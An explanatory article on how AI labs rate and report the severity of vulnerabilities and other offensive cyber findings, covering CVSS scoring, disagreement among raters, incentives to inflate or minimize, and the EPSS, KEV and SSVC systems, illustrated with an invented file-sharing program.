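# How AI labs should score and report the severity of offensive cyber findings

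## What a severity rating says, and who gives it

A severity rating is a label for how much harm a flaw in a computer system could do if somebody exploited it. The usual labels are Low, Medium, High and Critical, typically based on a score from 0 to 10. Software makers and the organizations that run their software use these ratings to decide which flaws to deal with first, because they don't have time to deal with them all at once.

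AI labs have become a major source of such ratings. Their models search other people's code for flaws and can often write attacks that exploit them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which the lab Anthropic gave selected partners access to its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the partners identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Most of those flaws were still secret at the time, so outsiders had little besides the ratings to judge them by.

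A finding here is anything a lab reports from offensive security work, including software flaws, test results and actual attacks. Inflation means reporting a finding as more severe than the evidence supports, and minimization means reporting it as less severe.

### One flaw, from discovery to public score

Suppose that schools and small firms share files with an open-source program called Paperboat. The program is invented, but the steps that follow are typical. A lab runs its model over Paperboat's source code, and the model points to the routine that unpacks uploaded zip archives. The routine never checks the names of the files inside, so a file with a crafted name would land outside the upload folder. At this stage the flaw is only a candidate, meaning that nobody has checked it. The model also proposes the first severity rating, 9.8 out of 10, on the grounds that any visitor could overwrite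 Paperboat's settings and take over the server. The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page lists scores of 9.0 and above as Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 as Low.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real and how severe it is. A file saved in the wrong folder might be just a bug, a programming mistake that doesn't affect security. It is a vulnerability if it lets someone do what the system's security rules forbid. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public list of vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability in terms of harm to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system keeps working). The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns entries on that list for Erlang ecosystem software, applies a more practical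 test. The flaw must exist in a released product, an outside attacker must have a realistic way to trigger it, it must do meaningful harm, and it must break a protection the software was meant to provide.

A researcher at the lab sets up a test server and builds an archive that overwrites the settings and gives the researcher control of the server. That archive is an exploit, meaning working code or steps that turn a vulnerability into a breach. The researcher also finds that only users with an account can upload anything. The account is a precondition, something an attacker must already have for the attack to work. The model had missed this precondition, so the rating drops to 8.8, High.

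The lab now writes privately to Paperboat's maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software, and withholds the details until a fix exists or a set period has run out. Security people call this coordinated disclosure. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, says the vendor should validate the report and rank it against others. By then, the lab's rating may already have affected the disclosure schedule. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for a Critical or High vulnerability and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released if that comes sooner. These periods apply to reports from January 1, 2027, and replace a 90-day deadline. Paperboat's maintainer reproduces the attack and agrees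 that the flaw is real, but points out that the installation guide tells administrators to make the settings file read-only. Where they have done so, an intruder can only damage other users' files. The maintainer therefore rates the flaw 5.4, Medium. Anthropic would generally defer to the maintainer here.

The maintainer releases a fixed version, and the flaw gets a CVE record, a numbered public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Only a CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, can issue one. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) puts the number of CNAs at 458 in mid-2025, most of them software vendors and the rest a mixture of research groups, open-source projects, bounty platforms and others. The CNA most closely connected to the product, often its supplier, has the right of first refusal. Suppose a foundation is the CNA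 for Paperboat. It assigns the number CVE-1900-0001 (the CVE Program sets aside the prefix CVE-1900 for examples) and must publish the record within 72 hours of making the number public. The record must name an affected product and the type of flaw, and include a description and a public reference. A severity score is optional, but the foundation adds one, copying the maintainer's 5.4.

The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the nonprofit that manages the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), notes that base scores usually come from the organization that maintains the vulnerable product, or from someone scoring on its behalf. Until recently, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service, also aimed to add its own score to every CVE record. But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the staff could not keep up, according to NIST (2026), the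 agency that runs the database. Since April 15, 2026, NIST has no longer routinely scored vulnerabilities that already have a score from their CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). It now prioritizes three groups for full analysis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026): flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in US federal government systems, and flaws in software that the government has designated as critical.

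So the public will probably only ever see the 5.4 for Paperboat. The lab's 8.8 will stay in private correspondence unless the lab publishes it or somebody asks NIST for a separate score. If the foundation had published no score and almost no details, and NIST had then taken up the record, the score could have been very different. NVD analysts assume the worst case wherever information is missing, so they give a 10.0 to a vulnerability with no published details.

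### Severity, risk and capability

The administrator of a school that uses Paperboat also has to decide whether to install the new version tonight or during the holidays, and a severity score cannot settle that for her. According to FIRST, the base score reflects characteristics of the flaw that stay constant over time and assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where the software runs. It includes nothing specific to her school. Risk combines severity with the likelihood that someone will exploit the flaw and how exposed the particular system is. A Critical flaw in a program that she has installed but never connected to a network can wait, while a Medium flaw may be her most urgent problem if 900 pupils have upload accounts and the settings file is writable.

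The NVD page states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." CERT/CC likewise warns that scores do not always match the priorities of vendors or the people running the software. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows for this difference by shortening its target to seven days when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using a flaw, however the maintainer has classified it.

Capability is also distinct from severity, because it is a property of the model that found the flaw. The two are easy to confuse because labs often announce a model's findings and its abilities in the same post. A model might combine four subtle memory errors into a complete takeover of a game emulator that a few dozen hobbyists still use. That takes great skill but endangers hardly anyone. Another model might search the software of a popular home router for the word "password" and find one that the manufacturer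 left in by mistake. A beginner could do that, yet the flaw would leave millions of homes open to intruders. The severity of a finding is therefore weak evidence of how capable the model is.

The published evidence on Glasswing includes measures of both severity and capability. The count of 10,000 is about severity. The independent evaluations that *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites are about capability, and they found Mythos Preview well ahead of the strongest publicly available models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those evaluations make it more believable that the model could find thousands of serious flaws, but they cannot confirm any individual flaw's rating. A count is also hard to interpret as a measure of capability, because the people and tools around the model may have contributed to the result. For that reason, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting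 Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI bug-finding, proposes that such campaigns report the engineering effort behind their tooling separately.

### What "severe" means for each kind of finding

Paperboat represents the most familiar kind of finding, a flaw in someone else's software. Severity has its ordinary meaning here, and the software's maintainer can dispute the rating.

Labs also publish the results of tests in which a model attacks practice systems. These tests harm nobody and often reveal no new flaw to fix, so a result is severe if it suggests that the model would help real attackers do serious damage that would otherwise be impossible or much harder. Labs' safety frameworks set thresholds for this, called capability levels, and a model that reaches one triggers extra safeguards. Tests can overstate what a model can do, because a practice network with no defenders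 watching it is easier to break into than a bank. They can also understate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and mentions reports that outside parties built better tools around some models and got more out of them than tests before release had shown.

A third type of report covers attacks that criminals or governments carried out with a lab's model. These attacks have victims, so severity starts with the damage, meaning what the attackers took or broke and how many organizations they hit. Such a report nearly always also describes how much of the work the model did, and it can exaggerate this even when its account of the damage is accurate. If the attackers would have got in anyway with ordinary tools, the model contributed little, however severe the attack was. Evidence about the model's contribution is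 thin, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

Weaknesses in cryptography fit the usual scales worst. Cryptographers measure an attack by the work it takes. If trying every key of a cipher takes 2^128 operations, a method that takes 2^126 is four times faster and counts as an academic break, but it threatens nobody because 2^126 operations are still far from feasible. A method that takes 2^60 would be a disaster if the cipher were widely used. So severity depends on how much work the attack still takes and how widely the algorithm is used. It also depends on time, since replacing an algorithm everywhere takes years and an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now to read later. The CVE Program allows records for algorithms that advances in computing power have made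 insecure, but it leaves the decision to the CNA.

### Who gains from a high rating, and who from a low one

For independent researchers, the incentive is mostly money. Many companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities and typically pay more for severe ones. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) found that money was the top benefit of bounties. Nine of the hunters interviewed argued that pay should follow severity, while seven thought it should reflect their effort. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) note that hunters' reports routinely describe what a flaw could lead to as well as what it demonstrably does. One of their examples is a missing password check when a user changes an account's e-mail address. The flaw was labelled 8.1 on the bounty platform Huntr, while the NVD gave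 it 3.5. The higher score counted a takeover of the whole account, which the reporter had never claimed. Vendors and researchers agree on Huntr's labels together, so the researcher's greed does little to explain the higher score.

Attention is another reason to rate a finding high. Some finders give a vulnerability a name and a publicity campaign, as happened with Heartbleed and Spectre. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* concludes that a branded vulnerability is no more dangerous technically, though the publicity can force vendors to prioritize it over other work. Security companies have a further reason to rate findings high, since alarming ones help sell the product that produced them.

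However, some hunters in the 2023 study looked mainly at the payouts for low and medium flaws, because they thought they were unlikely to find anything worse. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) adds that programs classify severity imperfectly, which weakens the incentive to look for severe flaws. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, now that AI has made candidates cheap to produce, companies that pay for reports have more reason to separate the reports that save them work from those that only add to it.

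Vendors have the opposite interest, because a low rating means less urgent work and less embarrassment. CERT/CC describes vendors who threaten legal action to keep a report from coming out. But vendors also know things that outsiders don't, and their lower scores can be correct. Zhang and colleagues found that one cause of disagreement is that some products ship with extra protections switched on, which makes a flaw harder to exploit in those products than in the original software.

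The same study examined some 27,000 records on which a CNA and the NVD disagreed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors tend to score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD and researchers about 1.1 points lower. The vendor figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a regression that compares vendors with other kinds of CNA. The baseline of that regression is about 1.5 points below the NVD, so the two roughly cancel out for vendors. Researchers score well below the NVD on either reading, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that finders always exaggerate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that rewards influence impact ratings on bounty platforms. They found more disagreement in those ratings, but overall scores were not significantly higher. Vendors may still understate severity, since a vendor that refuses to call something a vulnerability never produces a score to compare.

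Some upward drift in severity ratings occurs even when no one has a motive to inflate them. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, but justifying a low score means showing that no worse route exists, which reports rarely do.

An AI lab can have reasons to rate severity high or low. If it sells a security product or wants to show that its newest model is the strongest, severe flaws and high test results are good advertising. If it wants to release that same model to the public, it has reason to prefer a lower result, because reaching a capability level means extra safeguards and perhaps delay. When the lab reports an attack made with its model, a dramatic account advertises its vigilance and the model's power, while a dull one helps it avoid questions about why its safeguards failed. Deferring to maintainers, as Anthropic says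 it generally does, is a real check on how the lab rates a single flaw, but much less of a check on a total that the lab announces before most of the maintainers have given their own ratings.

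## CVSS: how the standard score is computed and why raters disagree

Paperboat's three ratings, 9.8 from the model, 8.8 from the lab and 5.4 from the maintainer, are all CVSS base scores. A fixed formula computes the base score from the answers to eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, so two raters' scores differ only if their answers do. The questions and formula below are from version 3.1. A newer version exists, but *CoSA* (2026), a paper on rating severity with language models, describes the 3.x versions as still the most common in databases and industry.

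### The eight questions

A CVSS score is based on eight questions, called metrics. Four concern how easily someone can carry out the attack, three the damage, and one, Scope, how far the damage reaches. The weights come from FIRST's specification.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
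| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (with Scope Changed: Low 0.68, High 0.50) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something first | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches something under separate protection | Unchanged or Changed; selects the formula |
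| Confidentiality (C) | How much the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Some answers don't mean quite what their names suggest. Adjacent covers attacks from within Bluetooth range or the same local network, but an attack that requires being somewhere inside a company's internal network still counts as Network. Attack Complexity is High when the attack can't succeed at will, for instance because it depends on the exact timing of two processes. The attacker's skill doesn't affect this rating, since FIRST tells raters to assume an attacker who knows the target system well. An ordinary user account counts as Low privileges and an administrator's account as High.

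Scope is Changed if a flaw in one component lets the attacker harm another component that a different security mechanism protects. For example, a flaw in a program that the operating system isolates in a sandbox might let an attacker take over the rest of the computer. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application, even if it has its own access controls.

For the three damage metrics, the rater counts only what the attacker gains. An attacker who could already read every file and can now also change them has gained nothing in Confidentiality. A rating of High means a total loss, or a partial loss with direct and serious consequences, such as the theft of an administrator's password.

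If an attack works only in a certain configuration, FIRST tells the rater to assume that configuration. Paperboat's installation guide advises making the settings file read-only, but under this rule that advice should not lower the base score, because the full attack works wherever somebody skipped the step. The lab's 8.8 is therefore the better base score, and the 5.4 is right only for schools that followed the guide.

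### From eight answers to one number

Raters record their answers in a CVSS vector, a string of abbreviations separated by slashes. A vector that starts with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N describes a flaw that anybody on the internet can exploit at will, without an account or anyone's help. Suppose the rest of the vector records Scope as Unchanged and all three kinds of damage as High, so the attacker gets complete control of the vulnerable program and its data. When Scope is Unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

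- Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × impact sub-score
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. In the vector above, each of the three damage metrics has a weight of 0.56, so the impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148, and Impact is 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The sum is 9.760 and rounds up to 9.8, which is rated Critical.

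If the attacker needs an administrator's account, the weight for Privileges Required drops from 0.85 to 0.27, and Exploitability becomes 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.235. Impact is still 5.873, so the sum is 7.108, which rounds up to a score of 7.2 (High). This requirement lowers the score by 2.6 points, although a successful attack does as much damage as before.

Suppose also that this administrator can use the flaw only to read a limited amount of data. Confidentiality is then Low, and the other two damage metrics are None. The impact sub-score is 1 − 0.78 × 1 × 1 = 0.22, Impact is 1.412, and the sum is 1.412 + 1.235 = 2.647. The flaw scores 2.7, which is rated Low.

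Paperboat's scores are calculated the same way. The attack requires a user account, which the model overlooked. Correcting this changes Privileges Required from None to Low and gives a score of 8.8. The maintainer also rated Privileges Required as Low, but rated Integrity and Availability as Low and Confidentiality as None, which gives 5.4.

The formula adds Impact to Exploitability, so preconditions can reduce only part of the score. An attack that requires physical access, an administrator's account, another person's help and lucky timing still scores 6.0 if it ends in complete control. A flaw that anyone can exploit at will over the internet scores at least 5.3, even if it reveals only the version number of a web server.

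When Scope is Changed, Impact is 7.52 × (impact sub-score − 0.029) − 3.25 × (impact sub-score − 0.02)^15, and the formula multiplies the sum of Impact and Exploitability by 1.08 before rounding. Requiring privileges also lowers the score less. These changes raise the administrator-only flaw's score from 7.2 to 9.001, which rounds up to 9.1, or Critical. A rater who is unsure about Scope is therefore choosing between Critical and the lower end of High for the same flaw.

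### The metrics that published scores leave out

FIRST meant the base score as a starting point, and version 3.1 has two optional groups of metrics that adjust it. The temporal group consists of three multipliers for things that change over time. Exploit Code Maturity runs from 0.91, when an exploit is only theoretical, to 1, when reliable exploits are widely available. Remediation Level runs from 0.95, when an official fix exists, to 1, when there is none. Report Confidence runs from 0.92 to 1, depending on how well the evidence supports the report. These multipliers can lower a score but not raise it. For example, a confirmed vulnerability with a base score of 9.8, a proof-of-concept exploit and an official fix gets 9.8 × 0.94 × 0.95 = 8.751, which rounds to 8.8.

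The environmental metrics let an organization answer the eight questions again for its own systems. A school that made Paperboat's settings file read-only can lower its answers about damage and get the maintainer's score of 5.4. It can also give each kind of damage a weight from 0.5 to 1.5, based on how much that damage matters to the school. If tampering with pupils' exam projects would be catastrophic, the school can give Integrity the highest weight, which raises its score to 6.0.

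Few people outside an organization ever see such adjustments. The NVD provides only base metrics, and vendors usually do the same. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, says the optional metrics are neglected mainly because they take time and resources. In version 3.1, leaving Exploit Code Maturity blank has the same effect on the score as choosing its highest value. A flaw that a lab found last week and reported only to the maintainer can therefore have the same published score as one that criminals are exploiting with automated tools.

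### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 on November 1, 2023, according to NVD's *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. Several of its changes address questions that raters found ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues note that it splits Attack Complexity in two, adding a metric called Attack Requirements. User Interaction now has three possible values, None, Passive and Active, according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. Raters no longer decide whether Scope has changed, and instead rate damage to the vulnerable system and to any other systems separately.

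Version 4.0 also drops the formula. It sorts the answers into six groups, and the combined result, which CERT/CC calls the MacroVector, determines the score. The temporal metrics have become the threat metrics, and each score now carries a label showing which metrics went into it. CYRISMA's *Understanding CVSS and What's New in Version 4.0* lists the labels as CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT with threat metrics, CVSS-BE with environmental metrics and CVSS-BTE with both. Unanswered threat and environmental metrics still raise the score, because FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) sets them to the values with the highest severity.

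Most raters have yet to switch to CVSS version 4.0. Garrity, in *Critical CVEs, CVSS v4, and the Adoption Gap No One Talks About*, counted 43,002 CVE records published in 2025, with about three weeks of the year left, and found a version 4.0 score on 25.9% of them. Adoption is narrower than that figure suggests, because one vulnerability database, VulDB, published about half of the records with such scores. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each scored more than 7,000 of the year's vulnerabilities without using version 4.0. Garrity says the usual reasons for not switching are limited resources, the need to change tools, and a belief that the new version adds more work than value.

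A change of CVSS version can shift severity ratings even when the flaws stay the same. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compared the scores of 113 vulnerabilities under versions 2 and 3. The average rose from 6.37 (Medium) under version 2 to 7.55 (High) under version 3. The effect of version 4.0 is harder to measure. Garrity found a smaller share of High and Critical ratings among version 4.0 scores, but most of the difference disappeared once he excluded VulDB's scores, which consistently record no damage to other systems. Anyone who counts severe flaws over several years has to check which version produced each score.

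### How consistently people answer the questions

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score short descriptions of real flaws. They averaged 6.5 years of experience with the system. Each participant used version 3.1 to score four flaws from a set of eight. Six of the eight were common types of vulnerability. The other two were what the paper calls security deficiencies, such as a web server that reveals its version number. These make other attacks easier but do no damage by themselves.

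The study focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope because rating them requires less detailed knowledge of the software than rating the other metrics. Participants disagreed on all three. For example, one flaw in Adobe Acrobat lets an attacker take control through a malicious PDF. About 60% of participants rated its Attack Vector as Local, which is correct according to FIRST's examples because the flaw is in a program that opens files on the victim's computer. The rest chose Network, often because the PDF would arrive by e-mail or from a website. For a similar flaw in Google Chrome, about 30% chose Local, although the correct answer is Network.

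Participants disagreed about how to score User Interaction for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. When the victim had to click a specially made link, 76% said the attack required interaction, but only 58% said so when the code sat on the page and ran for every visitor. FIRST says the correct value is Required in both cases, because the victim has to open the page.

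For every flaw in the study, whatever its type, about 60% of participants rated Scope as Unchanged and about 40% rated it as Changed. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. Vendors and official analysts still argue about Scope. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), an analyst rejects JetBrains's rating of Changed for one flaw because nobody had identified a security boundary that the attack crossed.

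These disagreements can change the severity rating of some flaws but not others. One flaw in the study, in a Cisco management program, had the same vector as the 7.2 example above. The roughly 40% of raters who chose Changed for Scope would have scored it 9.1 (Critical) instead of 7.2 (High) if their other answers matched the NVD's. For the cross-site scripting flaw whose script runs for every visitor, the four combinations of User Interaction and Scope all give Medium scores, between 4.6 and 6.4, if the other answers stay fixed.

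Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% changed at least one of their two earlier severity ratings. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed, with 27 rising and 24 falling, so the ratings were inconsistent but showed no clear drift towards higher severity. Ratings of typical flaws may be more consistent. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose two vulnerabilities that had divided participants more than similar ones, and the other two items were security deficiencies, which CVSS doesn't really fit. Participants also had only a short description of each flaw, while professional raters usually know a flaw in depth.

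The authors attribute most of the inconsistency to CVSS itself. Participants with more years of experience did not choose the correct answer more often, and all personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation. The metrics were ambiguous, and FIRST had spread its guidance over three documents. About 30% of participants had never read any of them, while those who consulted them during scoring did better. More than half thought that Availability covers access to data as well as the running of the service, but the guidance excludes access to data.

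Raters also disagree because they lack information about the flaw. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had built a working attack on runC, a tool for running programs in isolated containers, to score the flaw they had exploited. The analysts said the attacker needed administrator rights inside the container. None of the four organizations that had published scores listed that precondition, and three had said the attacker needed no privileges. The answers on Attack Complexity also differed, although every resulting score was still in the High severity range.

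Agreement can be much better when raters prepare together. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people worked through two practice examples, then rated threats using the CVSS 4.0 base metrics and ten factors specific to AI. In 111 of 120 cases, their answers gave the same severity band as the original rater's. These raters shared a rubric and looked at threats to a single system, so the result doesn't contradict Wunder and colleagues, but it suggests that a little calibration could make a lab's own ratings more consistent.

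An overwhelming majority of participants in the 2024 study agreed that CVSS scores depend on who does the scoring, yet three quarters called CVSS useful, and over 70% wanted to keep using it. They valued it for explaining severity to customers and as rough guidance on what to fix first, and some clients insist on it because they know the name. One participant described it as flawed but better than any alternative tried so far.

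### The main objections and FIRST's replies

The most common complaint is that organizations treat base scores as measures of risk. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% used CVSS to decide which flaws to fix first and 56% used it in risk assessments, but only 55% used the optional metrics at work. FIRST agrees and tells organizations to add the temporal and environmental metrics, and to consider factors CVSS omits, such as financial losses and danger to life. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, FIRST's guide for users of the scores, presents the vendor's base score as only a starting point. This is a fair answer to the charge that CVSS measures the wrong thing, but it does little for users who lack the time to make these additions. Other systems, such as EPSS, are meant to supply the missing information about exploitation.

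Another objection is that a score with a decimal place looks more exact than it is. There are 2,592 possible combinations of answers but only 101 possible scores, and the weights come from expert judgment. FIRST's committee sorted real vulnerabilities into Low, Medium, High and Critical, then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores fitted those bands. In a 2018 critique cited by Wunder and colleagues, Spring and others argued that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. FIRST accepts that some combinations land in the wrong band, but says that correcting one would cause worse errors elsewhere. FIRST tolerates a deviation of 0.5, so a flaw that its experts consider High can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

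NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* tested how well the formula matches the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. Scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40, from those of a system that followed the experts' opinions completely. The formula therefore reflects those opinions closely, though the test can't show whether they are right. Raters are the larger source of error, because a single different answer can move a score by more than two points. The difference between an 8.8 and a 9.1 therefore means very little, even though the first is rated High and the second Critical.

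Critics also object that CVSS rewards the most pessimistic reading of a flaw. Zhang and colleagues describe a vulnerability that can be attacked in two ways, one difficult and one easy, with different kinds of damage. Suppose the difficult attack gives complete control and scores 8.1, while the easy one only shuts the service down and scores 7.5. A rater who combines the easy attack with the worst damage gets 9.8, a Critical rating for an attack that nobody can carry out. Raters can also work backwards from the score they want. One participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues thought that a security deficiency deserved a Low score, and justified it by claiming that the attacker needed physical access.

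FIRST tells raters to score a reasonable worst case, counting only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, which would rule out the 9.8. FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector, so that readers can see which answers produced the number and challenge them. For example, a maintainer who sees PR:N in a lab's report can reply that the attack needs an account.

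## Ratings based on exploitation and urgency: EPSS, KEV and SSVC

CVSS base scores do not measure how likely an attack is. EPSS estimates that likelihood, KEV lists flaws that attackers have already used, and SSVC combines evidence of attacks with other facts to recommend an action.

### EPSS: the chance of an attack within 30 days

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every published CVE record a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting the flaw in the next 30 days. If the scores are accurate, observers will see attackers exploit about 5 of every 100 flaws that score 0.05 in that period. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* explains that FIRST publishes the scores daily and hosts the community behind them, while a company computes them.

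The first version of EPSS was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper by the system's developers. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, EPSS is now a machine-learning model with about 1,400 inputs, including collections of exploit code, reports on attackers and the NVD's data about each flaw. The model learns from attacks that a few security companies have recorded on their customers' networks.

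The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, while random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The company sells support and faster updates for EPSS, so it has an interest in these results.

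The developers of EPSS deliberately left out whether attackers have exploited a flaw before. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) explains that they tried including it, but the model gave too much weight to old attacks and became worse at predicting new ones. As a result, a flaw that criminals are using today can have a low score. The EPSS documentation tells users to trust evidence of exploitation over the score.

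### KEV: flaws that attackers have already used

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws known to have been exploited. It has no version numbers and does not score the flaws it lists. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw: it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. A failed attack on a decoy computer counts as exploitation, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept does not.

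The KEV catalog had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVE records. It covers only systems that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure, and private lists are longer. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploitation, added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the company recorded attacks using 61 of them on its decoy machines, and that CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

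Mell and Spring proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) to estimate how much such lists miss. It uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to calculate the probability that somebody has already observed an attack:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day period, reduced in proportion if the last period is shorter. One WordPress plugin flaw never had an EPSS score above 0.16, but its scores over 20 periods combined to give a LEV of 0.70. NIST published the proposal in May 2025 and warned that the metric's margin of error was unknown because the data needed to test it were not public.

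### SSVC: from answers to an action

In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), users answer a few questions about a flaw and look up the combination of answers in a table, which gives an action instead of a number. CERT/CC maintains the general system, with different outcomes for software suppliers, organizations that run the software, and coordinators. CERT/CC called the table a decision tree until release 2025.9, according to its *Use "Decision Table" Instead of "Decision Tree"*.

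The version that CISA (2022) published for governments and critical infrastructure has four inputs:

- Exploitation: none, public proof of concept, or active
- Automatable: whether an attacker can reliably automate every step up to and including exploitation
- Technical Impact: partial or total control of the vulnerable software
- Mission and Well-being: low, medium or high, depending on how much essential work relies on the software and how badly a compromise could hurt people

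The 36 possible combinations of answers lead to four possible actions. Track and Track* both mean patching on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for Track*. Attend means patching sooner than normal, and Act means patching as soon as possible. Analysts can't answer "unknown" and must instead choose the most reasonable assumption. CISA publishes its answers to the first three questions in CVE records, as Beardsley describes in *Unlocking Vulnrichment*.

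In June 2026 CISA turned a simpler version into a binding rule for federal civilian agencies, Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists the rule's four yes-or-no questions: whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain total control. The 16 combinations of answers lead to deadlines of 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next system upgrade, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Tenable. The previous rule gave agencies two weeks to fix nearly every recent flaw in KEV, however much damage it could do.

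### One 9.8 in all three systems

Suppose Paperboat's upload page really had been open to any visitor, as the model first assumed. The score of 9.8 would have been correct. An attacker could automate the attack and gain total control of the program. Mission and Well-being is medium because several schools rely on Paperboat to support essential work, but a break-in would not injure or bankrupt anyone. The EPSS scores in the table below are invented, and the last column assumes that a federal agency runs Paperboat on a publicly exposed server.

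| Stage | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV? | SSVC action | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lab and the maintainer know | 9.8 | No score | Not eligible | Track | None |
| The CVE record and a fix come out | 9.8 | 0.02 | No | Track | 3 days |
| Somebody posts a working exploit | 9.8 | 0.30 | No | Track* | 3 days |
| Attackers use the flaw | 9.8 | 0.40 | Yes | Act | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

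The base score stays the same throughout, while the SSVC action goes from routine patching to the most urgent category. SSVC can also reverse the CVSS ranking. If everything else is the same, a 7.2 flaw that requires an administrator's account but gives total control gets Attend once attackers are using it. It then ranks above the 9.8 flaw until attackers start using the 9.8 flaw too. For an ambulance service that couldn't work without Paperboat, the 9.8 flaw would get Attend from the start.

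CISA's two sets of rules treat the second row differently. The 2022 guide lets the schools wait for their normal update, but the 2026 directive gives federal agencies three days to update an exposed server, even though nobody has attacked it yet. When it announced the directive, CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The newer rule therefore depends less on evidence of exploitation, which may arrive too late to help.

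### How often attackers use flaws that AI found

In July 2026 VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities found with AI. Its researcher Patrick Garrity combined a collection of CVE records from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with one he had compiled of flaws credited to Anthropic. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities in the combined set, 14 (1.3%) were on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck had seen attackers use four of the 14 against its decoys.

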